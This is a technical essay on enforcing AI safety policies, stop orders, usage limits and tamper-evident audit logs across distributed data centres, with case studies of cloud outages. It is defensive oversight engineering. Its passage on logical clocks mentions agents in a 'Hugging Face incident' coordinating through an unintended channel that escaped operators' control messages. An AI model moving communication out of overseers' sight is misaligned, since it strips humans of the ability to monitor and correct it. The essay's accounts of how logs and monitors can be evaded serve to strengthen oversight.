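1. The authority's consensus group commits an operator's change and gives the policy the next version number, say 58.
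2. The group sends version 58 to every site, where the engines switch to it from version 57.
3. When a request arrives in Singapore, the engine there checks it against the local copy without contacting another site.

A site can't tell from the version number alone whether its copy is current. Version 57 may be a month old and still in force, or the group may have replaced it a minute ago. The group therefore also sends each site a regular message such as "at 14:02:00 the latest version was 57". The age of Singapore's copy is the time since the timestamp in the last message it received. If the messages come every ten seconds and the staleness bound is sixty seconds, Singapore can miss several in a row before its engines have to apply their rules for lost contact.

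Machines at the same site may also switch policy versions at different times. Suppose version 57 lets agents run code but not open outside connections, and version 58 does the reverse. If one machine checks the code against version 57 and another checks the connection against version 58, an agent can do both, which neither version permits. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google prevents such mixtures in the system of that name, which checks who may open what in Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. A monitoring program identifies the versions of the rules that every server in a cluster has, and the servers all use the same one for any one request. They can keep using these versions if they can't reach the database that holds the rules.

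### A suspended account and a new model

Rules can also go wrong when they arrive later than the thing they protect. For example:

1. At 14:00 an operator in Virginia suspends account 311 for using models to plan break-ins.
2. At 14:01, after the authority has confirmed the suspension, a colleague releases a more capable model to all customers.
3. The model reaches Singapore through the system that distributes models, but the new list of blocked accounts is late.
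4. At 14:02 account 311 sends a request to the new model in Singapore, and the engine accepts it.

The company had waited for the suspension before releasing the model, and the account got access anyway. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and describe two forms. In the first, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list and then asks Charlie to put new documents in the folder. If the system applies the two changes in the wrong order, Bob can read the new documents. In the second, Alice removes Bob from a single document's access list and Charlie then adds text to the document. If the system checks Bob against the old list, he sees the new text.

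A single numbered list of policy changes prevents the first form. It doesn't prevent the second, because the text (or the new model) travels separately from the list. Engines could avoid both by always asking for the latest rules, but each check would then need a long round trip and would fail in a partition. Zanzibar instead uses tokens, which its designers call zookies:

1. When a user saves new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether the user may do so. Zanzibar checks this against its latest data and returns a token with a timestamp later than every access change that protects the content.
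2. The application stores the token and the content in a single write.
3. Every later check on that content includes the token.
4. Zanzibar must base its answer on data at least as recent as the token. If the nearest copy is recent enough, it answers from there, and otherwise it fetches newer data from the leader.

An AI company with one consensus group could use the version number as the token. If suspending account 311 produced version 58, the release notice for the new model would read "requires policy version 58 or later". An engine in Singapore that still had version 57 would fetch version 58 or, if it couldn't, refuse requests for the new model. The older models would keep running, so failing closed would disrupt much less service than it does when every job depends on the check.

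The token sets only a minimum for how recent a copy must be. If Singapore loses contact at 14:30 and somebody suspends account 312 at 15:00, the copy in Singapore still satisfies the token, and account 312 can keep using the new model there. A staleness bound limits how long that lasts, so a system needs both the token and the bound.

Measurements of Zanzibar suggest that checks of this kind can be fast. Zanzibar holds more than two trillion permissions, copied to over 30 locations, and handles more than ten million queries a second. The five servers that vote on changes are all in the eastern and central United States, within 25 milliseconds of each other. A nearby copy can usually answer checks with a token more than ten seconds old, which are about a hundred times as common as checks with a newer one. At every point in a sample week, half of the checks with older tokens took no more than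 about 3 milliseconds, 95 percent took no more than 11, and 99.9 percent took no more than 93.

Pang and colleagues also report availability above 99.999 percent over three years, or less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter. They count a check as successful if the answer comes within 5 seconds, or 15 seconds for one with a new token, because electing a leader can take ten seconds. A four-second wait therefore counts as a success, though it would be a serious fault for an engine that produces fifty tokens of text a second. The figures come from Google and depend on its private network, so a company that copied the design might not match them.

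Zanzibar's way of choosing how old its data can be would be a mistake in a safety policy. When a request has no token, the server picks an age that nearby copies can probably satisfy, and it may raise that age if too many reads have to leave the area. This keeps answers fast, but safety rules would be most outdated when the network was performing worst, so their age needs a fixed maximum.

### Stricter at once, looser after confirmation

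Some changes don't have to wait for a vote. If *A*(*v*) is the set of actions that version *v* allows, version 58 tightens version 57 when it allows nothing new:

> *A*(58) ⊆ *A*(57)

A site can apply a change that tightens a policy as soon as it receives it from an authorised sender. If the group later fails to commit the change, the site will have refused some permitted requests but let no forbidden ones through. But a site that loosens a policy by mistake can release what the policy was meant to hold back.

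Many changes tighten one rule and loosen another. Until a site has confirmation, it can allow only what both versions allow, *A*(57) ∩ *A*(58). If version 57 permits code and email while version 58 permits code and web browsing, agents in Singapore lose email at once but can't browse until the site has confirmation. If both versions use the same classifier but with different thresholds, the site uses the lower one. A new classifier will probably score some requests higher than the old one and others lower, so a threshold of 0.8 on one isn't comparable with 0.8 on the other. The site could run both classifiers during the change and refuse whatever either one rejects, which would take twice the computing.

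To confirm a looser policy, a site needs proof that the group committed it and that no stricter policy has since replaced it. A site that is cut off cannot get the second proof. Suppose version 58 opens the newest model to every customer at 14:00, Singapore loses contact at 14:30, and version 59 limits the model to 12 organisations at 15:00 because somebody has found a way round its safeguards. If Singapore relied only on proof that version 58 was committed, it would leave the model open to every customer until the network recovered.

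To prevent this, the company can make a looser policy expire unless it is renewed. Singapore applies version 58 only while it keeps receiving messages that name the latest version, and returns to a stricter baseline when its copy passes the staleness bound. With a bound of 60 seconds, Singapore closes the model at 14:31, half an hour before anybody asks for it. If version 59 never comes, customers there lose access unnecessarily, so the baseline should restrict only the riskiest functions.

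Tightening a safety policy can also do harm. A lower threshold might block a hospital's questions about overdoses, and anyone who can tighten rules without a vote can cause an outage. A site could let such a change expire after an hour unless the group commits it. This safeguard would not cover a policy that accidentally blocks every request by crashing the engine.

### Faulty policies at every site

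A system that copies policies everywhere within seconds does the same with faulty ones. In June 2025 this took down Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud has authorisation and is within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's own report:

1. On 29 May Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release.
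2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Copies reached every region within seconds.
3. In each region Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed, then did the same each time it restarted.
4. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 they had used a "red-button", built in as a precaution, to turn off the faulty part everywhere.
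5. Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest, the restarting programs all read the database at once and overloaded it, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Identity and Access Management* lists the incident's duration for that service as 2 hours and 54 minutes. Google promised to spread global data in steps, keep new code switched off by default, and make restarting programs wait a random time before retrying. It also decided to split Service Control into modules that fail open, so requests still go through when a check breaks.

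Failing open is sensible for a quota, since the worst result is that some customers use more than they paid for, but it would be a poor rule for a list of blocked accounts. Google didn't say whether its authorisation checks would also fail open. For an AI company, the separation is probably the more useful half of the decision, because it lets the quota check fail open while the check on blocked accounts fails closed.

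Cloudflare had a similar outage on 18 November 2025 (Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Every few minutes, its servers receive a new file listing the request features that a machine-learning model uses to detect bots. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software could accept at most 200. A change to database permissions added duplicate entries that pushed the file over this limit, and the program that handles customers' traffic crashed when the servers received it.

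Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At first only part of the database produced the faulty file, so the network failed and recovered every few minutes, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after staff stopped new files and sent out an old one that worked. The last services recovered at 17:06.

An older version of the program had a fault that matters more for AI safety. It gave every request a bot score of zero without crashing. Cloudflare uses low scores to mark likely bots, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors. In an AI classifier where a high score means danger, the same fault would let every request through without raising an error.

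Cloudflare listed more global kill switches among its remedies, but a kill switch set off the next outage on 5 December. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually releasing a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch meant for misbehaving rules. The command went through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds and couldn't roll out changes gradually.

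Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code failed when it tried to read the rule's missing results. The bug had existed for years. Sites carrying about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors from 08:47 until 09:12 UTC, when the company finished reversing the change. Cloudflare believed that projects it had started after November would have helped to contain the damage, but they weren't finished.

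The fast channel spread the fault within a minute, but it also delivered the correction within a minute, so slowing it down would have delayed the correction too. For a stop system, the more useful lesson is to test each type of stop. Operators rarely use the system, and stopping a job, an account and a model may each run different code, so a drill that stops only a job could miss a bug like this one.

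### Staged rollout and urgent rules

Cloudflare finished its repairs in spring 2026. It now releases most configuration changes that affect customers' traffic in stages, as it already did with software. These changes go through a tool named Snapstone, which monitors for errors and automatically reverses a faulty change. For some services, Cloudflare sends changes to its free customers first.

Releasing a policy in stages limits the damage from a faulty policy but delays a good one. Suppose a new policy applies to 1 percent of traffic, then 10, 50 and 100 percent, with ten minutes between stages. A fault that shows up in the first stage affects 1 percent of traffic for ten minutes. But if the policy is a rule against a new kind of attack, the staged release leaves 99 percent of traffic unprotected for the first ten minutes, 90 percent for the next ten and 50 percent for the last ten. The total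 exposure is the same as if all traffic had gone without the rule for 23.9 minutes.

Let *q* be the probability that a policy is faulty, *c* the cost of a minute of complete outage, and *h* the cost of a minute without the new rule. If a faulty policy sent everywhere at once causes a 40-minute outage, and stages reduce that to the equivalent of 0.1 minutes, stages are cheaper when:

> 23.9 · *h* < *q* · *c* · (40 − 0.1), or *h* < 1.67 · *q* · *c*

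If one policy in a hundred is faulty, releasing policies in stages is better when a minute without the new policy does less than a sixtieth of the harm of a minute of outage. An ordinary change to a threshold easily meets that condition. A policy to stop people extracting instructions for a weapon probably doesn't, and should go to every data centre at once.

The calculation assumes that the first stage reveals the fault. Google's staged release didn't reveal the fault because the new code never ran during it. A staged release of code should therefore include a harmless test policy that runs the new code. Silent faults are even harder to detect, since a program that only counts crashes will miss a classifier that scores everything zero.

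Operators can often avoid the choice by immediately blocking the accounts behind an attack, or stopping one model, and then releasing the general rule in stages. Adding an account to a blocklist uses code that runs every day, so it's much less likely to break anything than a new type of rule.

A stricter rule is supposed to increase refusals, so a monitoring program that treats refusals as errors would automatically reverse the rule as soon as it worked. An attacker could trigger this by sending large numbers of forbidden requests. Since removing a strict rule loosens the policy, it should require the same confirmation as any other loosening, unless engines are crashing. The restored policy also needs a new version number. If engines ignore versions older than the one they have, they will reject a second copy of version 57, so the group should reissue the old rules as version 59.

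### Checking a policy before using it

Both Cloudflare outages and Google's began with data that the receiving program didn't expect. Each engine can guard against this by examining a new policy before it discards the current one:

- Every required field has a value, and the file is within its size limit.
- Thresholds are between 0 and 1, and the accounts and models in the lists exist.
- With the new policy loaded in a separate process, a few known dangerous requests fail and a few harmless ones pass.

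The last check would catch a classifier that scores everything zero. The separate process should keep the engine running if a policy crashes the program that reads it, as Google's did. The authority should run the same checks before it accepts a policy, but the engines still need their own because software may differ between sites.

If a policy fails, the engine keeps the most recent version that passed the checks and worked, and raises an alarm. Cloudflare's systems now also use the old configuration where possible, which the company calls "fail stale", and otherwise fail open or closed as decided in advance for each case. The bot detector that caused the November outage would now fail open.

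The last known good version of a safety policy lacks whatever the new version was meant to forbid. If version 58 blocks 30 accounts and also contains a malformed tool rule, rejecting all of it leaves the 30 accounts active. An engine could accept the block list and reject the tool rule if the authority had marked the two as independent. The staleness bound should keep running after a rejection, because an engine that rejects version 58 is as far behind as one that never received it, even if its connection is good. Once the bound is exceeded, the engine should apply its rules for lost contact.

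### Limits that several sites share

Enforcing a usage limit requires a count that changes with every request. Suppose account 311 may send 10,000 requests a day, and the company has added Oregon as its fourth site. If a network failure isolates all four sites from one another and each compares only its own count with the full limit, the account can send 10,000 requests to each, or 40,000 in all. The sites can add up their counts correctly after they reconnect, but by then they may have served up to 30,000 requests over the limit.

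A smaller excess can occur without any partition, because each site's total lags behind the others. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, tested this in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. Clients reduced a shared counter that started at 6,000 and was supposed to stop at zero. With ordinary replicated counters, the clients took it below zero, and the excess grew with the number of clients.

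The solution adapts an older method for managing quantities such as bank balances and stock levels. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed that a long transaction could set aside part of a quantity when it began, and the database would guarantee that the transaction could use that part later, whatever other transactions did in the meantime. Balegas and colleagues apply this to data centres by dividing the amount left under a limit into rights and giving each site some of them. If 10,000 requests remain and there are four sites, each gets 2,500 and can use them without contacting the others. The total can't exceed 10,000 even if every link fails.

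They call the data structure a bounded counter. For each site *i*, it records the rights created there, *R*<sub>ii</sub>, the rights that *i* has given to each other site *j*, *R*<sub>ij</sub>, and the rights it has used, *U*<sub>i</sub>. The rights that remain at site *i* are:

> *R*<sub>ii</sub> + Σ *R*<sub>ji</sub> − Σ *R*<sub>ij</sub> − *U*<sub>i</sub>, summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

If Virginia created all 10,000, gave 7,500 away, later got 300 back from Oregon and has used 900, it has 10,000 + 300 − 7,500 − 900 = 1,900 left. The totals created, transferred and used only increase, so two sites can merge their copies by taking the larger value of each entry.

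The design is safe because only Virginia changes the entries for what Virginia has used or given away, so its copy of those entries is always up to date. Virginia may not yet have received the record of a transfer from Oregon, but then its count of its own rights is too low, which never breaks the limit. The bounded counter did not go past zero in the test in which ordinary counters did. It added about 2 milliseconds to each operation, with occasional longer delays when a site had to fetch rights from another.

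Fixed shares work badly when demand is uneven. Here is a day on which the four sites can't reach each other and most of the account's requests arrive in Singapore:

| Site | Requests | Served | Refused | Rights left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8,000 | 2,500 | 5,500 | 0 |
| Virginia | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Dublin | 300 | 300 | 0 | 2,200 |
| Oregon | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Total | 9,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 | 6,500 |

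The customer stayed within the limit, but the company refused 61 percent of the requests while 6,500 rights went unused. If it had divided the rights according to past demand, Singapore would have had almost 8,900 and served everybody. Dublin would then have had only 333, so a customer who moved work there during the failure would soon run out. (An unusual pattern is also what a stolen password would produce, so for some accounts the refusals may be welcome.)

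When the network works, sites can transfer rights before they run short. In the design that Balegas and colleagues tested, a site with few rights requests half the difference from a site with more, which sends at most half of what it has. If Singapore has 500 left and Dublin has 2,300, Dublin sends 900 and both end up with 1,400. During a partition, each side can use its own rights but can't send any to the other. If a site goes offline, the others can't use its rights until it returns. If it never returns, they can reclaim those rights using their copies of the counter, but total usage could then exceed the limit by the number of requests the lost site served after its last report.

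Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the limit is for. If it exists for billing, the company can allow 40,000 requests and send a larger invoice. A cap on an agent's spending is different, because the payments may be impossible to recover. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), a survey, mentions that the method extends to conditions involving several counters, so an agent's spending could count against its own cap and its owner's at once. Very small limits don't divide well. If an account may make three suspicious requests before somebody reviews it, four sites can't each have one, so it makes more sense to keep the count at one site and give the others no rights.

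### Bringing a site back

Reconnecting a site can cause a new outage if the site then carries out every action that was queued while it was disconnected. OpenAI had a similar incident on 4 March 2026, although a network partition wasn't the cause (OpenAI, 2026). A protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models, but other programs kept queueing changes based on increasingly outdated information about the system. When the pause ended, all the changes ran together and took several inference engines out of service at once. Errors and delays affected several models for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the machines by hand. OpenAI said it would add safeguards against running large batches of queued actions after a long pause.

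The queue contained instructions for a situation that no longer existed. A site that has been out of contact should fetch the current state and work out what to change, instead of replaying old instructions. If Singapore returns after two hours, a safe order is:

1. Keep the rules for lost contact in force, and fetch all stop orders.
2. Fetch the latest policy, check it and switch to it directly. If version 58 opened a model to everybody and version 59 closed it again, applying them one after the other would open the model for a moment.
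3. Merge the usage counters, and only then accept or send rights.
4. Resubmit any policy changes that staff in Singapore had prepared, each marked with the version they were looking at. If the policy has changed since, the group rejects the change and somebody reviews it.
5. Renew permissions and restart jobs a few at a time.

Zanzibar's clients use a check like the one in step 4. They read all the permissions on an object, including a special lock record, and their write succeeds only if nobody has changed that record since they read it. Stop orders don't need this check.

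Step 5 limits the rush that prolonged both Google's outage and Cloudflare's. Google had to slow the restart of programs in its largest region. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30, after the main fault was over. If 10,000 jobs are waiting in Singapore, the site can restart about 17 a second over ten minutes and pause the restarts if errors rise.

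## Usage logs

A site that reconnects also has to hand over a record of everything it ran while out of contact. Usage logs need much less coordination than restarts or policies, because sites only add entries and the company can merge the logs later by union, as it does with stop orders. Keeping the entries safe until they leave the site, proving that nobody has altered them, and detecting misuse while part of the log is missing are harder.

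### What an entry contains

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, specifies that an audit record should include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. An AI service's log needs more detail because several groups of people use it.

| Reader | What they look for |
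|---|---|
| Abuse team | Account, classifier scores, tool actions |
| Incident investigators | Job, model version, policy version, tool actions and their results, stop orders |
| Billing staff | Account, model, number of tokens |
| Regulators | Times of use, model version, the people who checked the results |

The log entry for a stop order should record the order's identifier, when the engine received it and when the job produced its last token. A company that logs only the identifier can show that it ordered a stop, but not that the job stopped.

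AI logs usually cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these records are insufficient for high-risk uses, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system over who does what and who is checking. OpenAI's September incident fits that argument. The run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, and a log of the engine's activity wouldn't show what the reviewers were doing in that time.

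NIST warns that an audit trail that includes inputs can reveal personal information, and many prompts are too long for a small log entry. The company can instead store the full text of each request elsewhere and put only a hash of it in the log. A hash is a short value, often 32 bytes, that a program computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. If the program also uses a secret key, outsiders can't identify short texts by hashing guesses. Vault, a program that stores passwords and other secrets, hashes most strings in its audit log with a key, according to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*. The company can later delete a user's text without changing the log entry.

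### From the engine to the merged log

Suppose account 311 has an agent in Singapore that pays an invoice:

1. Before the engine releases any output, it writes a start entry to disks on two machines at the site.
2. Before the agent uses a tool, the engine records the intended action. Afterwards it records the result.
3. The site numbers its entries in sequence, such as Singapore-90001 and Singapore-90002.
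4. A forwarding program sends the entries in batches to a central log store in Virginia. It deletes the local copies only after the store has confirmed them.
5. The store files each entry under its site and number, so the forwarding program can safely resend a batch.
6. If the store has 90001 and 90003 but not 90002, it requests the missing entry.

The engine records the payment before making it. If it wrote the entry afterwards, a crash in between could leave the payment out of the log. When investigators find an intended payment with no recorded result, they know to check with the bank.

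Numbering the entries shows when some are missing from the middle of a log, but not from the end. If the Singapore site burns down after writing entry 90500, and the store has everything up to 90400, the store's copy looks complete. Each site should therefore regularly send the number of its latest entry. These messages also stop during a partition, and it is then unclear whether Singapore has written more entries. Two different entries with the same number are more worrying, because either the site has restored an old backup or somebody has rewritten the log.

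### What a destroyed site takes with it

With synchronous copying, the engine waits until another location has stored an entry before releasing the output. With asynchronous copying, it releases the output once the local disks have stored the entry, and the copy follows later. The table assumes that Singapore handles 50,000 requests a second and writes one entry for each.

| Copying | Added delay | Lost if the site burns down on a normal day | Lost if it burns down after six hours without contact |
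|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, one batch a second | None | About 50,000 entries | 1.08 billion entries |
| Synchronous, to a second building nearby | 1–2 ms | Nothing if that building survives | Nothing if that building survives |
| Synchronous, to Dublin | At least 112 ms | Nothing | Nothing, but the site can't release output during the cut |

Many systems that copy synchronously can switch to asynchronous copying when the link fails. This keeps the service running, but if a site is lost while the link is down, all its unsent entries are also lost.

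A company can use both methods. It could send log entries for tool actions to Dublin before each action runs, and entries for ordinary chat a second afterwards. A customer would hardly notice an extra 112 milliseconds before an agent makes a payment. If the site loses contact with Dublin, it can turn off the tools and keep the chat running.

An attacker erasing evidence may be a more likely cause of a missing log than a fire, since fires are rare. NIST recommends storing audit records on a physically separate system, preferably with a different operating system, so that one break-in doesn't expose both the machine and its records. Another NIST control requires two people to approve a deletion.

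### Room for six hours of entries

At 4 kilobytes an entry, 50,000 requests a second produce 200 megabytes of log a second. Over a six-hour cut, the log reaches 4.32 terabytes, or 8.64 with a copy on a second machine, which fits on a few ordinary server drives. A week-long cut like the longest in the Microsoft study would produce 121 terabytes per copy.

In a real partition, many jobs would have halted long before six hours had passed because their permissions had expired. But the log link can fail by itself, for example if the central store is overloaded, while engines keep renewing permissions.

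OpenAI came close to this in 2025. According to ClickHouse (2025), which makes the database that holds OpenAI's engineering logs, the company was collecting petabytes of logs a day, and the volume was growing by more than 20 percent a month. A single petabyte a day would be 58 times the rate in the example. When OpenAI launched image generation in March 2025, log volume rose by half overnight and used up the spare processing capacity. Engineers added machines and began keeping only a sample of the entries, but a nearly one-line change to the database's code helped most, cutting processor use by 40 percent.

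Sampling is fine for logs that engineers use to find faults, since a common error will still appear in the sample. In a safety log, a discarded entry might be the only trace of an agent's first contact with an outside computer. A larger buffer is safer. Each copy in Singapore would need a 6.48-terabyte buffer to absorb a similar surge for six hours.

The link also needs spare capacity to clear the backlog afterwards. If the cut lasts *D* hours, the site produces *g* megabytes a second and the link carries *b*:

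> Time to catch up = *D* · *g* / (*b* − *g*)

A link that carries 300 megabytes a second takes 12 hours to catch up after a six-hour cut, because new entries use two thirds of its capacity. A link that carries 1,000 megabytes a second takes an hour and a half. If the link is slow, the site should first send the entries about stop orders, tool actions and high classifier scores.

### Which event came first

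Investigators can't always put the merged entries in sequence from timestamps alone. NIST gives tens or hundreds of milliseconds as examples of how closely an organisation might choose to synchronise its clocks. An engine that produces fifty tokens a second can output several tokens within that margin. Even perfect clocks would not show whether Singapore had already received an order when it produced a particular piece of text.

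In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed the logical clock as an alternative. Each site keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and includes the count in its messages. A site that receives a higher count than its own raises its counter above that count. An effect therefore always has a higher count than its cause, but a higher count doesn't prove that one event caused the other.

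A vector clock removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate count for each site. Here are four log entries about a stop on job 88:

| Entry | Clock time | Virginia's count | Singapore's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia records the stop | 14:02:10.000 | 12 | 30 |
| Singapore outputs text | 14:02:10.060 | 11 | 33 |
| Singapore receives the stop | 14:02:10.085 | 12 | 34 |
| Singapore outputs more text | 14:02:10.105 | 12 | 35 |

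One event can have influenced another only if none of its counts is higher than the other's corresponding count. According to the timestamps, Singapore produced both pieces of text after the stop. But the stop was Virginia's twelfth event, and Singapore had received only 11 when it produced the first piece. Neither the stop nor that text could have influenced the other, so the engine did nothing wrong. The second piece has a 12 in Virginia's column, which means Singapore produced it after receiving the stop, and someone should investigate why.

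Logical clocks track only messages that carry their counts. If an agent in Virginia leaves instructions on a public website and an agent in Singapore reads them, the counts won't link the two. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended, so counts on its own control messages would probably have missed their coordination. A compromised site can also write false counts. The Virginia site can guard against this by keeping a signed acknowledgement of each stop, which would contradict a later claim that the stop never arrived.

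### Proof that nobody changed an entry

Numbering log entries doesn't prevent tampering, because someone who controls the log can rewrite an entry and keep its number. A Merkle tree makes such changes detectable. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the internet standards body IETF, describes it as a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children.

In the hash tree for a log of eight entries, the bottom row holds the entries' hashes, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>8</sub>. The next row holds *h*<sub>12</sub>, which is the hash of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together, and likewise *h*<sub>34</sub>, *h*<sub>56</sub> and *h*<sub>78</sub>. The row above holds *h*<sub>1234</sub> and *h*<sub>5678</sub>, and the hash of those two is the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so the company commits itself to all eight entries when it signs and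 publishes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry 3, an auditor needs the entry, the root and three other hashes:

1. Compute *h*<sub>3</sub> from the entry.
2. Combine it with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *h*<sub>34</sub>.
3. Combine that with *h*<sub>12</sub> to get *h*<sub>1234</sub>.
4. Combine that with *h*<sub>5678</sub> and compare the result with the published root.

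Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of a billion entries contains about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, so a customer can check one entry without downloading the other customers' data.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains every entry of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the company published a root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. The auditor receives *h*<sub>1234</sub>, *h*<sub>56</sub> and *h*<sub>78</sub>. Combining the first two must give the old root. Combining *h*<sub>56</sub> with *h*<sub>78</sub>, and then *h*<sub>1234</sub> with the result, must give the new root. If somebody had rewritten entry 2 between the two publications, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

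An accidental change to a log breaks the proofs just as deliberate tampering does. In 2021 a single flipped bit damaged Yeti 2022, a log of website certificates run by the company DigiCert. The log's contents no longer matched its published root, and it had to stop accepting certificates.

A Merkle tree can't show that an entry is true or that an engine logged every job. If a compromised engine in Singapore runs job 88 without logging it, every proof still passes. The company can look for such omissions by comparing the log with records from other systems. For example, if the authority renewed job 88's permission forty times but the log has no output for it, either the job was idle or the engine didn't log its output.

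### Promising to publish later

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It lets people use a certificate before its entry is in the log, which is also what a cut-off AI site needs:

1. A certificate issuer submits a new certificate to a log.
2. The log's server immediately returns a signed timestamp. This commits the operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours.
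3. The website starts using the certificate, and browsers accept it together with the timestamp.
4. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, that is evidence that the log has misbehaved, as the IETF text explains.

In November 2016 Google's Aviator log missed the deadline by a few hours, so Google's own browser, Chrome, stopped accepting the log's timestamps for new certificates. Browsers also avoid depending on one log. The IETF draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) notes that browser policies often require two or more signed timestamps for each certificate.

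An AI company could send a signed receipt with each answer, promising to publish the hash of its log entry within 24 hours. With the slower link in the example, a six-hour cut and 12 hours of catching up would just fit within that deadline. The Singapore site can publish much sooner by sending the hashes first. At 32 bytes each, 1.08 billion hashes take up about 35 gigabytes, which the link's spare capacity can carry in six minutes. A cut of more than 24 hours would make even an honest site miss the deadline, so an auditor would also need evidence that the network was down.

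Until Singapore publishes a new root, anyone who controls the site can rewrite every entry made since the last one. If it normally publishes one every second, an attacker can usually change only a second's worth of entries, but a six-hour cut raises that to six hours' worth. Receipts that customers already hold would expose some of the changes. Write-once discs, another of NIST's suggestions, would also help. Six hours of full entries would fill 43 discs of 100 gigabytes each, but the hashes would fit on one.

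### Witnesses

A log's operator can also show different histories to different readers. The company might show a regulator a log in which job 88 halted on time, and show its own investigators the real one. Each version would have valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Laurie points out in an earlier draft of the Certificate Transparency standard that readers can detect this by comparing roots and consistency proofs. But they have to be in contact to do so, and a customer in Singapore may never speak to a regulator in Dublin.

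Independent witnesses do the comparing for them. A witness remembers the last root it signed for each log, and signs a new one only after receiving a proof that the new log extends the old. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. As with control servers that may have Byzantine faults, any two groups of *k* signers must share at least one honest member. With *n* witnesses, of whom *f* may be dishonest, this requires:

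> 2*k* − *n* > *f*

If one of five witnesses is dishonest, *k* has to be four. A witness stores only one root for each log and doesn't need to read the entries, so customers, universities or rival companies could act as witnesses cheaply and without access to users' data.

A site that is cut off can't reach distant witnesses, so outsiders shouldn't rely on its newest entries yet. When the link returns, the witnesses can sign a root covering the whole backlog. A witness in the same city, with its own connection to the site, could keep signing while the site is cut off, which would leave an attacker far less time to rewrite entries.

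### Whether to stop when logging fails

If an engine can't record what it does, the company must decide whether to keep it running. Control AU-5 in NIST's catalogue requires organisations to alert staff when logging fails. The organisations can also choose to overwrite the oldest records, stop recording or shut the system down, or they can do nothing more. A stricter optional version requires a full or partial shutdown, or reduced service, unless the system has a backup log, which may record less than the main one.

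Vault is stricter by default. It doesn't respond to a request if none of its audit devices, the places where it writes its log, can record the request. HashiCorp says that ignoring failed audits "opens an avenue for attack". It recommends at least two devices, and if one fails with an error, requests still go through as long as another works. But if a device hangs, so that a write never finishes, all requests wait until someone fixes it, even if the other devices are fine. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as an example of a cause. An inference engine that sent its log directly over the network could hang in the same way, which is a good reason to write to a local disk first and have a separate program forward the entries.

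Windows has a setting that halts the machine when it can't log a security event. Microsoft's *Audit* explains that two security certification schemes require systems to prevent events they can't record. The setting is off by default, and a checklist from the security company Tenable recommends leaving it off. With the setting on, an attacker can force a shutdown by flooding the log with events, and the halt may permanently damage data. Machines with the setting on also kept running when the disk was full, because the software treated a full disk and a full log as different events, and Microsoft had to issue a fix.

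For AI engines, the response could depend on how much of the logging still works:

| Fault | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The central store is out of reach | Alert staff, keep writing locally |
| The local buffer is half full | Switch to short entries for ordinary chat |
| The buffer is nearly full | Turn tools off and accept no new agent jobs |
| No local disk accepts entries | Halt agents at once, and chat too unless people's safety depends on it |

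Singapore fills half of a 4.32-terabyte buffer in three hours. If it then cuts each entry from 4 kilobytes to 200 bytes, the other half lasts 60 hours instead of three. An account number, a job number, the versions, the time and a hash fit into 200 bytes. Keeping full entries for tool actions would shorten the 60 hours.

An attacker may want to fill the buffer, either to shut the site down or to push older entries out. The site should therefore never overwrite entries that it hasn't forwarded, and it should limit how much log data one account can generate.

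A stop order must work even when the log is broken. Vault's audit system skips a few operations, including sealing, so an operator can lock Vault even while a broken log blocks other operations. An engine should likewise halt a job first and record the stop afterwards. If it had to record the stop first, a full disk would keep the job running.

### Misuse spread over several sites

Merging logs late can delay the detection of misuse even if no entry is lost. Suppose the company reviews any account that makes 100 suspicious requests in an hour, and account 311 sends 80 an hour to each of the three sites. The merged log records 240 an hour, so the account reaches the limit after 25 minutes. If the central store is down for six hours, no site counts more than 80 in any hour, and the engines answer 1,440 suspicious requests before the logs are merged.

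Detection then has to wait for the backlog to arrive. If each site sends its oldest entries first at 300 megabytes a second, the first 25 minutes of entries take about 17 minutes to arrive. Counts of suspicious requests per account contain far less data, so sites should send those first.

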